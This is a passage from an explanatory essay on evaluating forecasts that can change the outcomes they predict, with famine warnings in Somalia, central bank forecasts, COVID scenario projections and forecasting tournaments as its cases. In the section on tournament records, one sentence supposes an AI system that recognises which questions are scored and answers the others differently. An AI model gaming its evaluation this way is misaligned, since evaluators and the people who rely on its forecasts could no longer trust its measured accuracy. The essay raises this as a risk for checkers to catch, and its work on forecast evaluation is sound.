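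None of these steps requires or authorises hospitals to withhold forecasts. A monitoring plan could include cases where the forecast was withheld, but it could also rely on recorded outcomes, which in the running example make a false forecast of 22% look more accurate than a true one of 40%. This matters more now that manufacturers can retrain some devices without a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer may make changes that follow an authorised plan, which must include performance requirements. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warned in 2023 that if developers could update models freely, the bias from naive updating could go unnoticed. Performance requirements would not prevent this if manufacturers tested each new version on patients whose care the old one had changed.

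Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a specific regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. For now, a hospital that wants to withhold its own model's forecasts should take the plan to its ethics board, as the Michigan researchers did, and tell the board how much risk each group of patients would bear.

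## Forecasts of single events with high stakes

A hospital can test forecasts by withholding some of them, because it has thousands of patients and withholding one forecast does limited harm. A government warned of a famine, an epidemic wave, a banking crisis or a war has only one case, and it would not ignore the warning just to test it. In this section, the baseline world is the one in which nobody takes the action the warning calls for, such as sending food.

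### Why the earlier methods fail

Suppose a system correctly forecasts a 70% chance of famine by December if no aid arrives. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the government decides by lot whether to send aid, with a 5% chance of withholding it. Inverse-propensity weighting would count a famine in the unaided country 20 times. The estimated risk therefore has a 96.5% chance of being 0% and a 3.5% chance of being 2,000%. The expected estimate is 70%, so the method is unbiased, but neither possible estimate is useful.

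Observing a single case without aid would provide only weak evidence about the risk of famine, since a famine is just 2.3 times as likely if the risk is 70% as it is if the risk is 30%. In practice the government always sends aid, so there are no cases without it to observe. Without further assumptions, the risk of famine without aid could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

If no famine follows a warning that prompted aid, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the aid may have worked. Suppose the risk of famine is 80% without aid and 10% with it if the warning is sound, but 10% without aid and 5% with it if the warning is a false alarm.

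| Chance of no famine | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|
| Sound warning | 20% | 90% |
| False alarm | 90% | 95% |

If no aid is sent, a season without famine is 4.5 times as likely after a false alarm as after a sound warning, but if aid is sent, it is only 1.06 times as likely. Someone who initially thought a false alarm and a sound warning equally likely should therefore still see a 49% chance that the warning was sound after aid is sent and no famine occurs.

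A financial warning can cause the failure it predicts. If a regulator announces that a bank is about to fail, depositors may withdraw their money. If the bank then collapses, the collapse alone does not show whether it would have failed without the announcement.

### Somalia in 2022

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government's aid agency set up in 1985, projects hunger for each district months ahead. It uses the five-phase scale of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of 16 organisations that also makes its own projections. Phase 3 is "crisis", phase 4 is "emergency" and phase 5 is "famine".

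In 2022, the IPC projected famine in the Somali districts of Baidoa and Burhakaba between October and December. FEWS NET said the projection assumed no food aid would arrive in November and December. Aid did arrive, and the districts stayed in phase 4, one level below famine. In a statement on UNICEF's website, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia credited the increase in aid, which had reached about 6.8 million people by October.

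The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Somalia* (2022), a report by an independent panel, allows a more careful verdict because it checks the projection's four assumptions separately:

- **Aid would be inadequate.** It increased, though faster in some sectors than in others.
- **Rainfall would be well below average.** It was below normal, but less severely than forecast.
- **Prices would keep rising.** Most stabilised at a high level, although water prices did not.
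- **Epidemics were likely.** Measles killed many people, and cholera cases rose.

Aid probably prevented some deaths, but it does not fully explain why the outcome was better than projected. The rainfall is especially informative because aid cannot affect it. The projection was too pessimistic about rain, so the risk without aid was probably lower than it had seemed in July.

The committee also reported many excess deaths, even though conditions never crossed the famine threshold. A checker who records only whether a famine occurred would treat this season like an ordinary one. Recording death rates and malnutrition gives more information.

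An earlier crisis in Somalia came closer to showing what happens when decision makers do not act on a forecast. FEWS NET (2022) reports that warnings came months before the 2011 famine, but donors sent too little aid and hundreds of thousands of people died. The famine supports the 2011 warnings, but this single case cannot show whether a famine would have followed in 2022 without action.

### Grading famine warnings over many districts

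Evaluators have more data if they grade every district's projection than if they grade only the famines. *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) did this for 25 countries from 2009 to 2020. FEWS NET's projections were right 84% of the time, but accuracy fell sharply as hunger became more severe, and the wrong projections there tended to be too pessimistic. These patterns appeared to be connected with differences in aid, climate and conflict.

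*5 Key Reasons FEWS NET Should Be a National and International Priority* (2026) attributes the pessimism to successful aid. The essay reports that nearly 86% of the phase 4 projections that attracted aid were later reassessed as phase 3, and another 14% as phase 2. These shares add up to nearly 100%, so they probably describe only the projections that turned out too high. Showing that aid was responsible would require comparing the districts that received it with similar districts that got little. Such districts are hard to find because agencies try to send aid where conditions are worst.

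Overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to skill. In *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections*, Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues (2024) found that near-term projections for 24 African countries and Yemen were right about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for assuming that each area would stay in its current phase. FEWS NET scored about 92% in Uganda, which is usually food-secure, but only 57% in Somalia. Most of its record therefore comes from stable places, but famine warnings matter most where conditions are changing.

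Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues (2026), in *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*, compared FEWS NET with the IPC in Somalia from 2017 to 2025.

| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Projection matched the later assessment | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Projection too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Projection not severe enough | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| Average projected phase | 2.43 | 2.30 |
| Average assessed phase | 2.26 | 2.28 |

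When either system projected phase 4, a milder phase followed more often than phase 4 did. Seyffer and colleagues doubt that the response to the warnings explains much of this, because few schemes in Somalia yet released money in advance based on a forecast. But ordinary emergency aid does not depend on such schemes, and it reached millions of people in 2022, so they may be dismissing the explanation too quickly.

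Two of their other findings suggest that aid is not the whole explanation. The largest errors came near the end of major droughts or just after them, when forecasters probably expected the effects to last longer than they did. FEWS NET was also more pessimistic than the IPC about the same country receiving the same aid, so the difference must have another source, such as FEWS NET's longer lead times or different assumptions about how much aid would arrive.

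The later assessments are not an independent check either, because each organisation assesses the phases it projected. Seyffer and colleagues describe their results as a measure of internal consistency. An organisation that overestimates hunger in both its projections and its assessments would score well.

More detailed records of analysts' assumptions would make these forecasts easier to check. In December 2022, the Famine Review Committee could not endorse a projection of famine for the following April to June, but said that the analysts could publish it if they stated and quantified their assumptions. FEWS NET (2026) describes plans for databases of structured assumptions. If such a database recorded how much food the analysts expected to arrive in each district, checkers could later identify the districts where that assumption was correct and grade the projections for them separately.

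### Central banks and the interest rate they assume

Central banks have a similar problem. Many of them forecast inflation and growth by assuming that their interest rate will follow a set path, often staying unchanged, even if they expect to change it. If the rate departs from that path, a gap between forecast and outcome may be due to the departure and not to a poor forecast.

Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, devised a way to separate the two. A forecast is *efficient* if nothing the bank knew at the time could have predicted its error. Their test fits the equation

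forecast − outcome = γ × (facts known at the time) + β × (assumed rate − expected rate) + unpredictable error.

The β term accounts for the error that comes from assuming an unrealistic interest rate. The full version has a separate β for each quarter of the forecast. If γ is not zero after this adjustment, the bank failed to use information it already had.

Suppose a bank forecasts 3% inflation if its rate stays at 5%, although it expects to raise the rate to 6%. It raises the rate, and inflation is 2.5%. If a one-point increase lowers inflation by half a point, β is −0.5 and the assumption of a 5% rate explains the whole error. One forecast is not enough to estimate β, so Faust and Wright estimate it from many quarters.

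Nobody outside the bank knows what interest rate it expected, so one version of the test assumes that the bank agreed with financial markets. Faust and Wright applied this version to 85 forecasts from the Greenbook, which Federal Reserve staff prepare for its policymakers, and 22 from the Bank of England. They found evidence of inefficiency in both banks' forecasts. For American inflation two quarters ahead, 23% of the squared error was predictable from the forecast itself when the test ignored the assumed rate, but only 1% was predictable when the test adjusted for it. The remaining inefficiency was statistically significant but much less important in practice.

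The other version of the test uses actual interest rates and does not assume that the bank agreed with the markets. It found some evidence of inefficiency in the Greenbook's short-term growth forecasts and none at the Bank of England, where the test had little chance of detecting a problem with 22 forecasts and so few assumptions. In the published version of the paper, Faust and Wright (2008) warn that poor forecasting may go unnoticed for longer when banks publish conditional forecasts instead of what they actually expect. Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, still found little work on how to evaluate conditional forecasts, and developed tests for those from statistical models.

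The test is least useful for a financial crisis. It assumes that the actual interest rate stays fairly close to the assumed one and that the economy responds in proportion, but in a crisis a central bank may cut rates sharply while markets panic. An efficient forecast can also be far from the outcome if the bank knew too little.

A famine warning system could publish two forecasts, such as a 70% risk of famine without aid and a 15% risk with the aid it expects. Evaluators could check forecasts of the second kind against outcomes over many seasons. But different combinations of baseline risk and aid effect can produce the same 15% risk, so a good record on these forecasts supports the forecasts without aid only if there is separate evidence of how much aid reduces the risk.

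### Scoring the scenario that came closest

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub combined projections from several research teams, looking three to twelve months ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios, such as high or low vaccination combined with a more or less transmissible variant. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored 14 rounds by choosing the scenarios closest to what happened:

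1. Discard every week after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated passed 50% of national cases. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
2. For the remaining weeks, compare the scenarios with data on vaccination and with published estimates of the variants' properties.
3. Keep the closest scenario. If the data cannot separate two, keep both and weight them equally.

This left 292 weeks, 173 of which had two plausible scenarios. When an unanticipated variant disrupted a round, it arrived after 22 weeks on average.

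The combined projection's 95% intervals contained the true number of hospital admissions only 80% of the time, and a typical individual model's did so 42% of the time. On a score that penalises both misses and wide intervals, the combined projection beat an assumption of no change by 39% for admissions and 58% for deaths. It did worse than ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead, but those usually had much more recent data. It correctly identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It identified only 24% of increases, when hospitals most need a warning.

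Howerton and colleagues also tested their selection rule. If the models were good and the rule chose the right scenarios, those scenarios should have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a scenario with less realistic assumptions scored better, so the accuracy of a projection did not always come from realistic assumptions.

The rule has a more serious gap when warnings change behaviour. The researchers had no suitable data on how well people followed restrictions such as distancing, so they treated all restriction scenarios as equally realistic. A projection of a large wave may frighten people into staying at home, and this method could not detect that effect.

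The method also scores only projections for the policy the country adopted. A government deciding whether to vaccinate children needs to know how many more people would fall ill if it didn't. If it goes ahead, the method never scores the projection without vaccination. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions depend on the contrast between scenarios, which their evaluation doesn't measure. They suggest rerunning the models with corrected assumptions, which would test the models more cleanly, but still only for the adopted policy.

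### Signs that appear before help arrives

Some of the events predicted in a warning occur before anyone can respond to it. Suppose a system warns in July of a famine by December, and aid cannot arrive before October. The system also forecasts three signs for August and September, and estimates a 70% risk of famine if all three appear and no aid comes.

The government considers three possibilities:

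- The system is sound, and the 70% is right (30% likely).
- The system forecasts the signs well but exaggerates what follows, and the true risk is 20% (20% likely).
- The system knows nothing special about this season, and the true risk after the three signs is again 20% (50% likely).

The table shows the chance of each sign, given that the earlier ones have appeared.

| Sign | If the system forecasts signs well | If it knows nothing special | Ratio |
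|---|---|---|---|
| The rains fail | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Grain prices rise by a third | 75% | 60% | 1.25 |
| Child malnutrition passes a set level | 60% | 25% | 2.4 |

The price rise adds little evidence because prices usually rise when rains fail, whoever made the forecast. A checker who treated the failed rains and the price rise as independent would count the same evidence twice.

If all three signs appear, the combined ratio is 2 × 1.25 × 2.4 = 6. Multiplying the probabilities of the first two possibilities by 6 gives weights of 1.8 and 1.2, while the third stays at 0.5. The chance that the system is sound is therefore 1.8/3.5, or 51%, up from 30%. The estimated risk of famine without aid is 0.51 × 70% + 0.49 × 20%, or about 46%. If the first two signs appear but malnutrition stays below the set level, the chance that the system is sound rises only to 34%.

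More signs of this kind could never raise the chance that the system is sound above 60%, because a sound system and one that exaggerates the last step forecast the signs equally well, so their odds stay at 3 to 2. Telling them apart requires cases in which the signs appeared and little help came. Suppose the system had given the same 70% chance of famine in one earlier season of this kind, and a famine followed. That outcome is 3.5 times as likely if the system is sound, and would raise the chance that it is sound from 51% to 79%. This assumes that nobody picked the season because it ended in famine. People remember neglected warnings that came true better than those that didn't, so a checker should look for every such season.

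Signs that are closely tied to famine tend to be easier for people to change. Nobody can change the rainfall, but an accurate rainfall forecast is weak evidence of whether families will starve. Malnutrition is much closer to famine, but local charities may respond to it within days. Traders who read the warning may also hoard grain and make the price forecast come true. The system should therefore publish its forecasts of the signs in advance, and checkers should record when each kind of help began.

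### Later regions and earlier crises

Aid rarely reaches every district at once, so an evaluator can observe what happens without it in the districts still waiting, as in the Korean hospitals before they adopted cardiac arrest warnings. If damaged bridges happen to delay food convoys to five districts, the evaluator can compare the forecasts for those districts with conditions just before the food arrives.

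Five districts may provide little evidence, because the same drought affects them all. If half the variation in outcomes is common to the whole region, the five provide about as much information as 1.7 independent districts. The cause of the delay may also affect the outcome in other ways, since a broken bridge keeps out traders too. In Somalia, hungry people moved to towns where they could get aid, which changed conditions in both places. The Famine Review Committee found a significant lack of data from the large area controlled by the armed group al-Shabaab. A region that aid workers cannot reach may most closely resemble the baseline world, but they may be unable to measure hunger there.

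Developers can get more test cases from past crises by training a model only on information from before each crisis and asking it to forecast what followed. This is difficult with a language model, because its training text may include later accounts of the crisis. Removing everything written after a certain date solves that problem, but the developers still know how the crisis ended and may keep adjusting the model until it gets the famous cases right. They should settle the model's design before testing it, and test it on many periods, including ones without a crisis.

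Past outcomes also reflect whatever aid arrived at the time. Bertetti and colleagues note that researchers have used FEWS NET's data to train and evaluate predictive models since at least 2019. Like a risk score trained on treated patients, such a model could predict past seasons accurately and still badly underestimate the risk in a year when donors send no aid.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

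Related forecasts must fit together, and evaluators can check this before anything happens. Suppose a system gives a 60% risk of famine without aid and a 50% chance that the rains fail. It also puts the risk without aid at 80% if they fail and 20% if they don't. The last three numbers imply an overall risk of

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%,

so at least one of the four is wrong. Similarly, the risk of famine by March cannot exceed the risk by June. And if a donor promises food, the forecast for the world without aid should stay the same unless the promise reveals something new about conditions on the ground.

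Patton and Timmermann, in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multihorizon Bounds*, developed statistical tests of whether a series of forecasts is rational. Forecasts made further ahead rest on less information, so they should vary less around the long-run average, and their errors should be larger. Some of the tests need no data on outcomes, so they are useful when the baseline outcome never occurs. Patton and Timmermann applied their tests to the Federal Reserve's Greenbook forecasts.

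Consistency is much easier to achieve than accuracy. If the system halved its two conditional risks to 40% and 10% and gave an overall risk of 25%, its forecasts would be perfectly consistent, whether or not they were right. An AI system that derives every answer from one mistaken assumption can also be consistent. These checks can therefore expose a bad forecaster, but passing them is only weak evidence that a forecaster is good.

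### What a record on smaller questions is worth

Public forecasting tournaments and benchmarks score AI systems and people on questions such as who will win an election or what a price will be next month. A single forecast barely affects most of these outcomes, so evaluators can grade it directly against what happened. A good record shows that a forecaster can find relevant information and turn it into sensible probabilities. This is a reason to take a famine warning from that forecaster more seriously than one from a system with no record, but there are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the record.

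Public questions normally ask what will happen, including any response. Suppose a country has a 70% risk of famine without aid and 10% with it, and there is a 90% chance that donors will send enough. The best answer to "Will there be a famine this year?" is

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10% = 16%.

A forecaster with an excellent record will have learned to give answers like this one. If it also answers 16% when asked about the risk without aid, its public record won't show the mistake, and donors who read the answer as the baseline risk may decide that no aid is needed.

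Overall scores also hide failures on rare questions, as the hospital's average Brier score could for its high-risk forecasts. If 20 of 1,000 questions concern serious crises and a forecaster answers all 20 with probabilities 30 points too high, its expected average score worsens by only 0.0018. FEWS NET carries the same risk because its forecasts are less accurate where hunger is most severe. A system that can tell which questions count towards its score may also answer the others differently.

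The most useful small questions are about the steps in a crisis forecast. For a famine, these include rainfall, harvests, grain prices and the number of malnourished children arriving at clinics. For a war, they might include troop movements and embassy closures. A good record on these questions is evidence that the AI can forecast the early steps, while a good record on elections or sports is mainly evidence of general forecasting skill. Neither shows how well the AI estimates the chance of disaster once the early signs have appeared and nobody acts.

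FEWS NET argues that AI can strengthen early warning systems but not replace them, and it is building causal graphs that show how one event is expected to lead to another. If an AI system publishes a probability for each link in such a graph, evaluators can score the early links every season. They can score the last link only when warnings go unheeded, as in 2011, so for that link they need separate evidence of how hunger leads to deaths when no food arrives.
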